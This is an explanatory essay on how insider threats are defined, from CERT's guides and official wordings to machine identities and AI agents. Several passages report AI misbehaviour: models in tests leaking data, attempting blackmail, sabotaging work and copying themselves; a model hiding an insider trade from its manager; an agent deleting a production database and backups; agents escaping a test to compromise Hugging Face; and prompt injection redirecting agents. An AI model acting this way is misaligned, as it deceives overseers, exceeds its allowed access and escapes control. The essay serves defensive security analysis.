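# Insider threats defined by access: people, machine accounts and AI agents

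## How insider access spread from employees to machines

An insider threat is the possibility that an actor with access to an organisation's systems, data or premises will use that access in a way that harms the organisation. The familiar case is an employee, such as a clerk who pays a relative out of company funds or an engineer who copies designs before leaving for a competitor. Researchers in the CERT programme, a computer-security group at Carnegie Mellon University, have collected such cases since 2001, at first with the United States Secret Service. Over the same period, the range of actors with access has grown. Suppliers' staff log in to their clients' systems, and programs log in too, many of them without a human operator. Specialists disagree about whether a program should be called an "insider", but its access is much the same as a person's.

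An organisation can turn outsiders away without hurting its own work, but insiders need access to do their jobs. If an employer denies a payroll clerk access to the payroll for safety, the clerk cannot pay anyone. *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes trusting people as giving them access to things of value. The employer can still decide how much access to give and watch how people use it.

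Malicious insiders are hard to spot through monitoring. Cappelli, Moore and Shimeall (2005), in *Common Sense Guide to Prevention and Detection of Insider Threats*, the first edition of CERT's guide for employers, pointed out that firewalls, intrusion detectors and electronic door locks are designed mainly for outside threats. Insiders get past them during normal work, and they know the procedures, including the ones that nobody enforces. Most of the people being monitored are also doing nothing wrong. In SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026), Mika Aalto, who runs the security-training company Hoxhunt, compares the search to looking for "needles in boxes of needles".

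### What a computer checks

A computer that controls access performs two checks. The first, authentication, establishes which identity is making a request. The user or program gives an account name and a credential, such as a password, key, certificate or token, which proves an identity or a right of access. The computer compares the credential with its own records. The second check, authorization, establishes what that identity may do. For each request, such as opening a file or issuing a payment, the computer looks up the account's permissions and allows or refuses it.

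Both checks verify an account or a credential, not the person using it. A fingerprint reader ties the account slightly more closely to a person, but the system behind the reader still receives only a message that a certain account has logged in. Three frauds and failures from the 2005 guide show the consequences.

Two temporary data-entry clerks and a permanent colleague stole almost $70,000 from their company through other employees' accounts. They entered valid payment data under their own names, then switched to the other accounts to change the vendor's name and address to those of a friend or relative. After issuing the cheque, they changed the details back. Every login succeeded, and the fraud lasted almost five months, until an accountant noticed that the company was issuing more cheques than usual.

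At a credit union, managers dismissed the system administrator without warning. His replacement disabled his personal account but left his route through the firewall open and did not change the password of the shared administrator account. That night, the dismissed administrator used the old password to log in from home and shut down the main server. No customer could access any money for three days.

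In the last case, an employee who handled medical and disability claims was promoted, and administrators gave her the permissions for her new post without removing the old ones. She could now enter a claim, approve it and authorise the payment, three steps the software was designed to keep separate. She used this access to pay her fiancé more than $615,000 over almost two years. Authentication correctly identified her each time, and authorisation worked as the administrators had configured it.

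Splunk, which sells monitoring software, adds in its post *The Insider Threat That Doesn’t Sleep* that the two checks establish who or what acted and whether the system permitted it, but not whether anyone expected it. The record of a valid login doesn't show motive either. Rex Booth, the security chief of the identity-software company SailPoint, told SecureWorld that when someone or something uses legitimate credentials, it is very hard to tell malice from a mistake or a stolen account.

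### The widening among people

CERT's guide went through seven editions between 2005 and 2021, and its description of the insider widened over that time. In 2005 Cappelli and colleagues addressed most of their advice to employers worried about employees, but the offenders in their files already included contractors, temporary staff and recently dismissed workers. One contract programmer quit after a government body cut his access to a system under development. He then got back in three times in two weeks through a backdoor with administrator rights, and downloaded source code and password files. The offenders had no common profile, ranging from late teenagers to people of retirement age and from low-paid clerks to executives.

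By its third edition, *Common Sense Guide to Prevention and Detection of Insider Threats* (Cappelli, Moore and colleagues, 2009) formally defined a malicious insider as a current or former employee, contractor or business partner who has or had authorized access and "intentionally exceeded or misused" it to the organisation's harm. The inclusion of business partners reflected the researchers' recent observation that more of the crimes were being committed by employees of trusted partner firms, whom the victims had let into their networks and systems. Such employees may never have been on the victim's payroll, so the victim's personnel department has no file to close when they leave.

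In 2012 the Software Engineering Institute, the part of Carnegie Mellon that houses CERT, published the *Common Sense Guide to Mitigating Insider Threats, Fourth Edition*, which drew on more than 700 cases. The guide made a small change to the definition of a malicious insider, replacing "misused" with "intentionally used". From that edition on, the term means someone who intentionally exceeded or intentionally used their access in a harmful way. The new wording more plainly covers a person who does deliberate damage while staying within their permissions.

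In the fifth edition, the Software Engineering Institute (2016) added a second definition of an insider threat, for cases without malicious intent. It covers a person with the same kinds of access who, by acting or failing to act, causes harm or substantially raises the chance of serious harm later. The institute had in mind accidental data loss and phishing, in which a fraudulent message tricks the recipient into giving up a password or opening a harmful file. This was a larger change than adding another job title, because an investigator no longer had to find a malicious motive to call an event an insider incident.

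The CERT National Insider Threat Center's *Common Sense Guide to Mitigating Insider Threats, Sixth Edition* (2018) folded malice and accident into a single sentence about "an individual who has or had authorized access" to an organisation's assets, and extended the harm to include workplace violence. That sentence contains no list of jobs. What makes someone an insider is the access, past or present. (The introduction to the same edition still prints the older definitions, with their employees, contractors and business partners, so the change was not a clean break.)

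In the seventh edition, Gardner, Horneman and colleagues (2021) kept the sentence but changed business partners to "trusted external entities" elsewhere in the guide. They also kept the word "individual". Similarly, *Defining Insider Threats*, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, still had "his or her authorized access" in July 2025. Their 2021 guide's password advice includes the rule "Every account must be attributable to an individual." The need for this rule is shown by one of the guide's cases, in which an employee found that someone had logged in under her username a few hours earlier, when she had not touched her computer. Investigators traced the login to a former contractor using a shared account. The organisation had failed to change the account's password after dismissing him.

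The guide's source material is also about people, partly because of how CERT gathers it. Gardner and colleagues describe a repository of more than 3,000 incidents in which a court convicted the perpetrator or found them liable. It is not obvious how such a collection could include harm that a program caused with no human offender.

The surveys in the guides also do not show whether insiders have become more or less of a problem, because the earlier and later figures measure different things. In surveys of 2004 and 2007, insiders accounted for 29 and 31 percent of electronic crimes whose perpetrator respondents could identify. The figures for 2015 and 2017 are 23 and 20 percent, but they count events that respondents knew *or suspected* were the work of insiders, and the guides give them as shares of electronic crime events in general.

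### Accounts with nobody at the keyboard

Gardner and colleagues advise organisations to name a person responsible for every account. An organisation that does this can still have many accounts that software uses and the named person never logs in to. An identity that software uses is called a machine identity, or non-human identity, and four arrangements are common.

A **service account** is a standing account that a program uses to log in and act. For example, a backup program that copies an office's files every night has an account with a name, a password or key, and permission to read every folder it must copy, which may well be more than any one employee can read. The access lasts until someone disables the account, which can take years because there is no departure to trigger the procedure that closes an employee's accounts. The programmer who wrote the backup software and the administrator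 who scheduled it chose its actions in advance, so nobody makes choices while it runs. However, a person who learns the password may be able to log in under the same account and do whatever its permissions allow, as the dismissed administrator did at the credit union.

An **API key** is a secret string that lets whoever has it call a service. (An API, or application programming interface, is the set of requests that a service accepts from other programs.) An online shop might keep a parcel carrier's key on its web server, so that each order produces a shipping label and a charge to the shop's account. The key permits only those requests. It works until the carrier's expiry date, if there is one, or until somebody cancels it, and a copy works as well as the original. It is slightly odd to call a key a holder of access, since the person or program that has the key chooses what to do with it.

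A **workload identity** is an identity that a computing platform issues to a running program. Suppose a company runs a program on rented cloud servers to shrink customers' photographs. When the program starts, the platform, which has a record of what it started and where, supplies a signed token that the program presents to the photo store. The token expires, often within an hour or so, and the platform supplies new ones for as long as the program runs. This removes the long-lived password that somebody might write down or leave in a file, and a thief who copies the token has only a short time to use it. The program's permission to read the photo store outlasts each token and remains until an administrator changes the configuration. As with the backup program, the code determines in advance what the program does.

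An **AI agent** is a system built on an AI model that chooses and carries out actions through tools to complete a task. *The Rise of the 'Non-Human Insider'* (Kron, 2026) gives the everyday example of a worker who asks an agent to summarise support tickets and goes to lunch. Within minutes, the agent has searched several systems. The agent works in a loop, which starts when the model receives the request and a list of tools, such as a ticket search or a database query. The model produces a call to one of the tools, and ordinary software around the model runs the call and adds the result to the input for the model's next choice. The loop ends when the model produces an answer or reaches a limit that the developers set.

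The model has no access of its own in this arrangement. It works through tools that use a service account, an API key, a workload identity or the worker's own login, so an agent usually relies on other machine identities. An administrator can grant access for one task and withdraw it afterwards, or leave it in place. Morey Haber of BeyondTrust told SecureWorld that organisations are giving agents broad and often persistent permissions. He gave no figures, and he has an interest in the matter because BeyondTrust sells access-control products.

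The main difference between AI agents and earlier forms of machine access is that a person gives an agent a goal but doesn't choose the steps. An API key does nothing by itself. A service account or workload identity normally runs fixed code, which a reviewer can read to find out what it will do. An agent selects its own steps and uses each result to choose the next one, which is why Splunk distinguishes it from a script that merely runs faster. The same request may lead to different searches on different days. A reviewer can see what an agent could do from its list of tools and permissions, but no file sets out in advance what it will do. A writer in Security Magazine similarly distinguishes a plain language model, which, like a library, leaves any action to its user, from an agent that uses credentials and triggers actions itself.

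The distinction between AI agents and ordinary programs is not always clear. An agent with two tools and strict rules about their order is close to an ordinary script, and a program running under an old service account may now call a model to decide its next step. An account's name is therefore a poor guide to how the software using it chooses its actions.

Access also passes from one holder to another, sometimes through several in a row. Delegated access is access that one actor deliberately gives another to act on the first actor's behalf. An employee delegates access when she lets a scheduling application read her calendar, and she can usually withdraw that permission without changing her password.

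Inherited access is access that an actor gets from the environment it runs in or the user session it uses, without a separate grant. A coding assistant that an employee starts on his laptop can often open every file he can, although nobody decided that it should.

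## Choosing between a definition by person and a definition by access

Anyone who builds a threat model has to decide who counts as an insider, and the official definitions differ. Nearly all of them limit the term to people. They vary more on whether an insider has to intend harm, whether someone who has left the organization still counts, and whether knowledge is enough without a login.

### The official wordings

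The National Insider Threat Task Force, which guides US federal agencies, defined the insider threat in 2012 as the threat that an insider will use "her/his authorized access, wittingly or unwittingly" to harm the security of the United States (quoted in Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026, *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*). CISA uses almost the same definition for its parent, the Department of Homeland Security, and suggests a more general one for everyone else, in which an insider is any person who has or had authorised access to an organisation's resources, or knowledge of them. The insider threat is then the potential for that person to do harm with the access or knowledge, whether through malice, complacency or accident.

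The Intelligence and National Security Alliance (INSA, 2015) brought US officials and companies together to write a new definition because most existing ones left out some part of the threat. The new definition covers a person who has or once had access and who either breaks a law or policy in a way that causes or could cause harm, or commits a destructive act such as workplace violence. The person does not have to act with malice. A clerk who follows every rule and still exposes a customer list is hard to fit into this definition.

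Britain's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA) no longer requires intent in its definition of an insider. Until May 2023, it defined an insider as a person who "exploits, or has the intention to exploit" legitimate access for unauthorised purposes, so an employee who left a laptop on a train was not an insider. The new definition covers anyone who has, or previously had, authorised access to the organisation's resources or knowledge of them. NPSA explained that people also do harm without intending to, and that most definitions in the literature were based on access rather than exploitation. It also wanted to distinguish everyone with access from the few who become dangerous, so it now calls the first group insiders and reserves "insider threat" for an insider, or group of insiders, who intends or is likely to cause harm. CISA uses "insider threat" for the possibility that an insider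 will cause harm, so British and American analysts can mean different things by the term.

Only one of the official definitions of *insider* can include software. The online glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives three definitions. One comes from RFC 4949, a 2007 glossary of internet security terms, and starts with "An entity inside the security perimeter". The other two start with "Any person with authorized access" and differ only in the resources they mention. NIST uses the entity definition in its guide to securing industrial control systems and a person definition in SP 800-53, its general catalogue of security controls, so a company that follows both documents has two definitions of its insiders.

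The two wordings differ in more than the noun. NIST's entity is an insider only if it uses its access in a way that the people who granted it did not approve. A backup account doing its nightly work does not qualify, and a threat model on this basis could not list the account until something had gone wrong. Under the person wordings, access alone is enough. (The computer scientist Matt Bishop and colleagues avoid the yes-or-no question with a formal definition in which an actor can be more or less of an insider.)

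| Wording | Who can be an insider | Must the insider mean harm? | Former access | Knowledge without access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Insider Threat Task Force, 2012 | A person, by implication ("her/his") | No | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| INSA, 2015 | A person | No, but the act must break law or policy, or be destructive | Counts | Not mentioned |
| CERT, since 2017 | An individual | No | Counts | Not mentioned |
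| CISA, general version | A person | No | Counts | Counts |
| NPSA, until May 2023 | A person | Yes, in effect: the person exploits access or intends to | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| NPSA, since May 2023 | A person | No | Counts | Counts |
| NIST, from RFC 4949 | An entity | No, but the use must be unapproved | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| NIST, from SP 800-53 | A person | No | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

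Because CISA and NPSA include knowledge in their definitions, a retired engineer who remembers how the alarms work still counts as an insider years after handing in her badge. The rule is harder to apply to software. A service account can do nothing once an administrator closes it, but a model that a company has trained on its own documents may still reproduce parts of them after administrators have withdrawn every credential. Pistillo and colleagues cite a report that US defence data has already been used to further train one model.

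### An agent sends the wrong drawing

An invented case helps to compare the arguments about machines. A defence contractor gives an AI agent a service account that can read project files and send documents to suppliers. An engineer asks the agent to answer a supplier's question about a bracket. The agent attaches a restricted drawing that the supplier has no right to see. The account has permission to read and send the drawing. Nobody has stolen a password, and the engineer did not ask the agent to send the drawing.

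American contractors that handle classified information already have insider threat duties, which the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency's *Industrial Security Letter* (May 2026) summarises. The contractor must appoint an employee with a security clearance as the senior official in charge of its insider threat programme, keep written procedures, and train every cleared employee before they see classified material and once a year after that. The contractor and its cleared employees must report anything that could affect an employee's eligibility for access "or indicate a potential threat".

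Those last five words might cover an agent, but the rest of the letter is about employees, and the agent in the example has no clearance to review. If the drawing is classified, the contractor probably has to report its loss anyway, under rules that apply no matter who lost it. But reporting the loss doesn't settle who should investigate the agent.

### Keeping the word for people

The practical argument for reserving the word "insider" for people is that much of an insider programme can only be applied to people. An employer can check a candidate's references, help a clerk who is in debt, and discipline or dismiss an offender. According to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Issues Updated Insider Threat Mitigation Guide*, CISA considers working directly with individuals who may be moving towards harmful behaviour one of the marks of a good programme. Security Today's *CISA Expands Insider Threat Guidance*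 (2026) reports that CISA also recommends a governing group with members from human resources, legal and privacy teams, though human resources staff can do little when the suspected threat is a service account.

Privacy is another reason to treat employees and software separately. An employer can usually record everything an agent does, but the law often limits how closely it may monitor its staff. Help Net Security's *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (2026) describes a survey of 600 corporate security chiefs by Trellix, a security vendor. They named privacy, legal and compliance limits on monitoring more often than any other barrier to detection, at 46 percent. If one programme covers both employees and software, managers may come to see the monitoring they use on software as normal for employees too.

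The survey also gives some support to a programme built around people. On average, the companies that had insider incidents attributed 43 percent of them to carelessness by employees and other trusted users, 29 percent to deliberate abuse by the same groups, and 28 percent to AI or autonomous systems. These figures count incidents as the companies classified them and don't measure severity.

Some specialists in AI risk also prefer to treat people and machines separately. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) proposes a template for the reports that AI developers have to write about their internal use of their models. It confines insider threats to employees and contractors, and gives "autonomous AI misbehavior" its own section. Both sections cover the same harms, such as sabotaged research or a stolen copy of the model, but they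 use different evidence. Developers would report on vetting and past security violations for people, and on tests that tempt the model to misbehave and studies of its internal workings for models. Delaney and colleagues would also keep the section on people confidential, because a published account of the safeguards could help a malicious employee get around them.

If the contractor defines insider threats by person, the senior official investigates the engineer, finds that she did nothing wrong and closes the file. The IT department then treats the agent as a fault. If the agent sends another drawing next month for a different engineer, the official clears that engineer too and still has no file on the agent.

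A separate programme for AI incidents would fill this gap, and Congress has considered one. The House defence bill of May 2026 would set up a programme for the Defense Department to report, track and analyse incidents that stem from its AI systems, according to MeriTalk's *House Unveils $1.15 Trillion Defense Bill for Fiscal 2027*. It is unclear whether the programme would cover an agent that a contractor runs for itself. The boundary between programmes also needs care, because Delaney and colleagues leave out failures that are not deliberate. If the agent merely misjudged which drawing was relevant, the incident would belong in neither of their two sections.

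### Managing the credential instead

Many security specialists doubt that the definition of an insider needs to include agents. They argue that an account's permissions limit the harm anyone can do with it, so organizations should correct the permissions, whether the user is a clerk, a script or a model. Administrators have managed service accounts this way for decades without calling them insiders. Cosgrove (2026) makes this case in the title of *AI agents don’t create new risk. They inherit it*, and adds that agents amplify existing risks through the access they inherit. NIST has taken a similar approach. In February 2026, its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on governing agents that includes standards for identity and authorization, according to IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?*

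Even people who call agents insiders often recommend managing credentials better. At an industry event described in MeriTalk's *AI Agents Could Become Agencies’ ‘Most Dangerous Insider Threat,’ Experts Warn*, Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told federal agencies that they might be deploying the worst insider threat they would ever face. He and the other speakers then proposed measures including limits on network connections, a separate identity for each agent and temporary permissions. An administrator could apply all of these without deciding how to define an insider.

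Aviv Nahum, who runs the insider-risk company Above Security, agrees that AI is not a new category of insider risk but draws a different conclusion. In SC Media's *Black Hat USA 2026* (2026), he endorses the argument of Phil Venables, a former security chief at Goldman Sachs and Google Cloud, that agents need no second programme. Nahum wants one programme to monitor the behaviour of people and agents and assess whether it is a concern, which goes well beyond checking credentials. In practice, this is close to a definition by access. Nahum has a commercial interest in the approach because he has a product to sell for it.

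The credential argument is weak because permissions explain how an act was possible but not why it happened. IT Brew describes an agent at PocketOS, a software supplier to automotive businesses, that encountered mismatched credentials during a routine task and responded by deleting the production database and its backups. The company's chief executive blamed a blanket permission to run deletion commands without confirmation. A narrower permission might well have saved the data, but it would not have explained why the agent dealt with a login problem by deleting a database, or what it would try next time with its remaining permissions.

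In the contractor's case, the identity team would review the service account and remove its access to restricted drawings. This is quick and probably the most useful single step. The senior official might not be told, because no employee is under suspicion. The contractor might also run the same model under four other accounts, and reviewing the first would give no one a reason to check them.

*A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) makes the general point that insider risk in agentic AI systems extends beyond stolen credentials to the behaviour of trusted agents. It says research shows such a risk, but its only reference for this is to the technology news site TechMonitor, so it is weaker evidence than it sounds.

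### Counting AI systems as insiders

*I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) defines the human insider as a person who betrays an organisation's trust by acting in a way that could harm it. The paper then replaces "person" with "entity" and applies the same definition to AI. It defines trust as a state of mind in whoever does the trusting, a willingness to be vulnerable because one expects good behaviour. On this reading, software can betray an employer's trust even if it has no feelings about doing so, as long as the employer relied on it and it did harm.

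In one experiment, a model traded shares on an inside tip and then hid the reason from its manager, which would be plain dishonesty in a person. Martin and Mercer point out that such behaviour can be explained without supposing that the model meant to deceive anyone. They still think the characteristics specialists use to sort human insiders can help with AI, provided nobody assumes the causes are the same.

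Pistillo and colleagues, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research and the AI Policy Network, argue in a June 2026 memorandum on US national security that AI models fit the official definitions of an insider. They reduce those definitions to two elements: authorised access, and actions that can do damage, intentionally or not. Models now run on classified defence networks, and GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform, has had more than 1.3 million users. In tests, models have leaked information, attempted blackmail, sabotaged work and tried to copy themselves elsewhere. Pistillo and colleagues conclude that the risk from models is "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from human staff.

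The word "functionally" is important here because the claim is convincing about consequences but less so about causes and remedies. A leaked document does the same damage whoever leaked it, but measures such as interviewing staff about their debts don't apply to models. The evidence of misbehaviour by models also comes mostly from tests designed to provoke it, and Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that models may not act the same way in ordinary use.

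The memorandum could have made its argument without evidence of sabotage or blackmail, because the official definitions cover accidents. A model that sometimes sends the wrong file already meets the second element. But a backup program with a bug meets it too. The same test covers every service account that could do damage, and the memorandum gives no reason to stop at AI.

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) draws a much narrower boundary, reserving "agentic insider threat" for an agent that acts against human intentions because its training went wrong, with no outside attacker involved. It adds that no test before deployment can detect such an agent. This is true only because the definition already describes an agent that behaves correctly under test and differently afterwards. A security team that adopted the term would have to find out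 why an agent did harm before it could decide whether the agent was an insider, whereas a team using a definition by access would know this before any harm occurred.

If the contractor counts its agent as an insider, the senior official hears about the drawing at once and can suspend the agent's access while somebody investigates. Pistillo and colleagues want programmes to set out in advance which behaviour disqualifies a model from access. But the official still has to decide whether to suspend the service account, the agent with its particular instructions and tools, or the underlying model, which other departments may also be using. This question does not come up with a person. The file on the agent may also distract from the manager who gave it access to restricted drawings.

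### The coverage gap, and changes since June 2026

Pistillo and colleagues argue that US insider threat programmes may not cover AI models. Most of the federal frameworks refer to "a person" or "personnel", because their drafters wrote them when only people could be insiders. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that a model could therefore be a higher risk than an employee with the same access, since the programmes do cover the employee.

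The textual part of the argument is sound, as the table of definitions shows. It does not establish that the gap exists in practice, because Pistillo and colleagues compare frameworks and do not follow an actual incident through an agency. An agency whose cybersecurity staff already monitor its AI agents may be protected despite a gap in its insider policy. But FedScoop's *Why federal agencies need to rethink trusted access* cites a bulletin from DCSA's own threat analysts, who found that 44 percent of the organisations they surveyed had little or no view of what their AI agents were doing. In those organisations, another team is unlikely to be covering the gap.

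No government appears to have replaced "person" with a broader term since the memorandum came out. CISA had an obvious opportunity on 9 September 2026, when it revised its *Insider Threat Mitigation Guide* for the first time since 2020. The new material on AI covers its use to manipulate or deceive people, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide With New Mitigation Advice*. Security Today also reports a warning that insiders with privileged access could corrupt a model's training data or alter its parameters. In both cases the insider is human, and AI is either the tool or the target.

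A Senate bill could have more effect without changing the definition. Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand introduced the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act on 29 September, which would create new reporting requirements for large AI contractors (Vincent, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, 2026). Contractors would have 72 hours to tell the Defense Department about any incident or development that presents an acute national security risk (The Vanguard USA, *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security*, 2026). On that description, the requirement would apply whether a person or an agent was responsible.

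The bill would cover the contractor with the stray drawing only if the contractor's AI contracts with the department, signed or sought, totaled at least $100 million. The contractor would also need to have spent at least $1 billion on AI research over three years, or to use a model from a company that had. Even then, one drawing might not be serious enough. The bill is in committee and has no legal force.

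The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI already treats some actions by models as insider threats, though it is older than the memorandum and applies only to AI companies that have signed it. Delaney and colleagues quote its requirement that signatories guard against insider threats, including "(self-)exfiltration or sabotage carried out by models". (Self-exfiltration means that a model copies itself out of its developer's systems.) Their own template, which they wrote partly to help companies comply with the code, nevertheless keeps models out of the insider section. A developer could use the template and still meet the requirement, because the code requires companies to guard against these acts but not to list them under a particular heading.

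### Inside one system and outside another

An agent can also behave like an intruder. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda for the field, expresses concern about agents "acting against the systems and infrastructure they operate within". Such an agent starts out with valid credentials and a legitimate task, as an employee does, but it may then look for weaknesses and get into systems it has no permission to use, as a hacker would. It may also follow a stranger's instructions because of prompt injection, in which someone places text in an AI system's input to redirect it. A defence designed only for insiders or only for outsiders would miss some of this behaviour.

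Help Net Security mentions a July 2026 incident in which AI agents broke out of a controlled test and compromised the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were inside the test with the operator's permission, but they were outsiders to Hugging Face, so the company could not have found them on any list of its own insiders, however broadly it defined the term.

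Gekker and colleagues based their priorities on the judgments of more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society. The participants ranked permission frameworks for agents third in importance. They ranked threat models for AI systems that attack their own hosting infrastructure fifth for cost-effectiveness, but outside the top ten for importance. Several of the researchers work for companies that sell testing or monitoring of AI systems and could profit from the recommendations. They disclose this, and independent reviewers checked the work with these conflicts in mind.

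Human insiders, like AI agents, can act under outside direction. CISA has a category for collusion between insiders and external criminals, and Martin and Mercer think the most dangerous human insiders are those a hostile state recruits and directs. But finding and persuading a spy takes time and leaves traces, while prompt injection may need only a sentence in a document that an AI agent will read.

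If the supplier in the invented case had hidden such a sentence in its question about the bracket, the team that handles intrusions would find no break-in, because the supplier sent an ordinary message through the proper channel. The senior official would find no disloyal employee. If the contractor treats the agent as both insider and outsider, the two teams compare notes and are more likely to find the sentence. They also have to agree on who is in charge, which is easier before an incident than during one.

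### A wording for a threat model

A threat model is a list of what could do harm and how. Its definition of an insider can differ from the one used by the personnel department, which needs to know whom it may vet, question or dismiss. The best definition for the threat model is any entity, human or machine, that has or had authorised access to an organisation's resources or knowledge of them. This combines NIST's word "entity" with the scope that CISA and NPSA use. The personnel programme can keep "person" and take responsibility for the people on the list. Each machine on the list needs a named person who is accountable for it and a named team that will act if it does harm.

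Under the definition by access, the contractor would have had the agent on its list before the drawing left the building, along with any other account running the same model. The identity team could change the permissions, the senior official would know about the incident, and anyone could open a case without treating the engineer as a suspect.

In the Trellix survey, 78 percent of security chiefs said their companies already included AI agents and machine identities in their definition of insider risk. Yet 52 percent had no insider-risk strategy in operation, and 68 percent said their policies did not deal with AI risks very well.

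The wording "has or had" could also make the list of insiders much longer, because a large company may have far more keys and tokens than employees, and every token that has ever expired would count. It makes more sense to list the identity that receives the tokens than the tokens themselves. A former identity should stay on the list only if some of its access could remain, for example through a copied key, an open connection or a model trained on the company's files.

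## Measuring the gap between intended and actual access

A list of everyone and everything with access does not show how much of that access is excessive. An employee who can open every file in the company appears on it once, as does one who can open only her own cases. Between 2008 and 2010, Matt Bishop and Sophie Engle of the University of California, Davis, Carrie Gates of CA Labs and several co-authors defined an insider by the gap between what an organisation wants an actor to be able to do and what its systems let that actor do.

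*A Risk Management Approach to the "Insider Threat"* (Bishop, Engle and colleagues, 2010) starts from five published definitions of an insider that do not agree. One requires permission to use the computers, another requires full control of part of a network, and a third requires only knowledge of the systems. All five involve access in some form. Bishop and colleagues treat knowledge as a kind of access and consider trust relevant only when it leads somebody to grant access or share information.

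### Four levels of policy

The method uses a hierarchy from Adam Carlson's 2006 master's thesis at UC Davis. The hierarchy separates four versions of a security policy, from what the organisation wants down to what can happen on its machines. In the 2010 chapter's example, Mary uses patients' medical data to compile statistics on where diseases are spreading.

| Level | What it describes | The rule for Mary |
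|---|---|---|
| Ideal (the "Oracle Policy") | What the organisation would authorise if it knew everything, including intentions | Mary may read patient medical data in order to compile statistics |
| Feasible | What a computer system could enforce | The account "mary" may read patient medical data |
| Configured | What administrators have set up on one particular system | The account "mary" may read files ending in "pmd" in the patient data directory |
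| Run time | What is possible on that system, flaws included | The account "mary" can also do whatever a software flaw allows |

An ideal rule has four parts: a subject (Mary), an object (the patient data), an action (reading) and a condition, which here is her reason for reading. The feasible level removes the condition and replaces Mary with her account. Rules at the remaining levels have no condition either. The computer cannot tell from Mary's request to open a record whether she is compiling statistics or planning to sell the data, and her employer cannot block the request because she needs the records for her work. The employer can try to deter a sale or detect one afterwards.

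Errors at the lower levels are often easier to fix. A gap can take rights away as well as add them. If somebody saves patient data under the wrong file name, Mary cannot read data she should be able to read. At run time, a bug in a privileged program might give her an administrator's powers, which nobody intended at any level.

A rule for departing employees can go wrong at every level. Ideally, anyone who leaves loses all access. In practice, administrators can't act until the personnel department tells them someone has left, and they may disable only the employee's main account. On the system itself, disabling the account means switching off the password and remote login, but a program the employee set up to email company data to a private address every night keeps running.

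Nobody could write out the ideal policy in full. Bishop and colleagues describe it as an oracle that correctly answers any question about what the organisation permits, and say that no computer could calculate its answers. Anyone measuring the gap therefore has to estimate intended access from job descriptions, case assignments or a manager's judgement.

One bank fraud shows how hard it is to build the purpose of access into a system's controls. *Case Studies of an Insider Framework* (Bishop, Engle and colleagues, 2009) describes how the chief teller of the Union Dime Savings Bank stole $1.5 million between 1970 and 1973. He entered "error corrections" that lowered customers' recorded balances and kept the difference in cash. The bank intended him to correct data-entry mistakes, but its system could not check whether a mistake had occurred. Requiring him to log a reason for every correction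 would have given an auditor something to check. However, he could have erased the entries if the system let him edit the log, and he could have entered false reasons even if it did not.

### The definition in words and symbols

Under Definition 1 of the 2010 chapter, a subject is an insider if it has different rights at two levels of the hierarchy. An insider attack occurs when an insider uses a right that exists at the lower level but not at the higher one.

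Let H(s) be the set of rights that subject s has at the higher level, and L(s) the set at the lower level.

- s is an insider if L(s) ≠ H(s).
- s commits an insider attack by using a right in L(s) \ H(s), which means the rights that are in L(s) but not in H(s).

We can include purpose by writing each right as an object, an action and a reason. H(Mary) contains (patient data, read, statistics) but not (patient data, read, sale). The computer does not check reasons, so L(Mary) contains both. This makes Mary an insider on her first day at work, before she has done anything wrong. The same is true of almost anyone whose permission depends on a reason. Bishop and colleagues acknowledge that most people who meet their definition pose little or no threat.

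*We Have Met the Enemy and He Is Us* (Bishop, Engle and colleagues, 2008) gave an earlier, narrower definition, in which an insider threat exists wherever a person's authorised privileges are greater at one level of the hierarchy than at a level above it. This can naturally be written as the requirement that L(s) \ H(s) contain at least one right. Under the 2010 wording, a difference in either direction is enough.

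Suppose a new nurse should be able to read her ward's records, but an administrator forgets to give her account any access. Her L(s) is empty and her H(s) is not, so she is an insider under the 2010 definition but not under the 2008 one. She cannot commit an insider attack, however, because L(s) \ H(s) is empty. The broader 2010 wording was deliberate, since the chapter's conclusion also covers actions that a higher level allows and a lower level forbids.

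In 2008, Bishop and colleagues raised the question of "insiders by omission", people who have too little access, and left it for later study. One of their 2009 cases seems relevant. In 2008, a computer engineer for the city of San Francisco refused to reveal an administrative password he had changed, which locked out the colleagues who were supposed to run the city's network. But the narrower wording also covers this case, because the city wanted its engineers to be able to change the password but not to keep it from everyone else, and the system could not separate the two.

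The 2008 wording is more useful for a threat model. Missing rights need fixing because they stop people from working, but they don't give those people any extra power to do harm. The 2010 chapter also concentrates on excess rights. The most practical measure of a policy gap is therefore L(s) \ H(s), with the ideal policy as the higher level and the configured policy as the lower one.

### More of an insider, or less

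Bishop and Gates, in *Defining the Insider Threat* (2008), call someone an insider only "with respect to access to some data or resource X". In their example, Alice and Bob both work remotely, and each has more privileges than the other on some of the company's systems. If the company is worried about printed documents leaving the building, the janitor is an insider but neither Alice nor Bob is.

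Job titles are a poor guide to who actually has access. Under role-based access control, administrators attach permissions to jobs, such as system administrator or help desk. Bishop and colleagues propose a more general model, attribute-based group access control, in which any attribute can define a group, such as being in the building after 5 p.m. A system administrator and a janitor who can both touch the servers belong to the same group, despite their different jobs. Before an election in June 2006, some poll supervisors in San Diego County kept electronic voting machines at home, in some cases for more than a week. Their families, who would not have appeared on any list of election jobs, had physical access to the machines the whole time.

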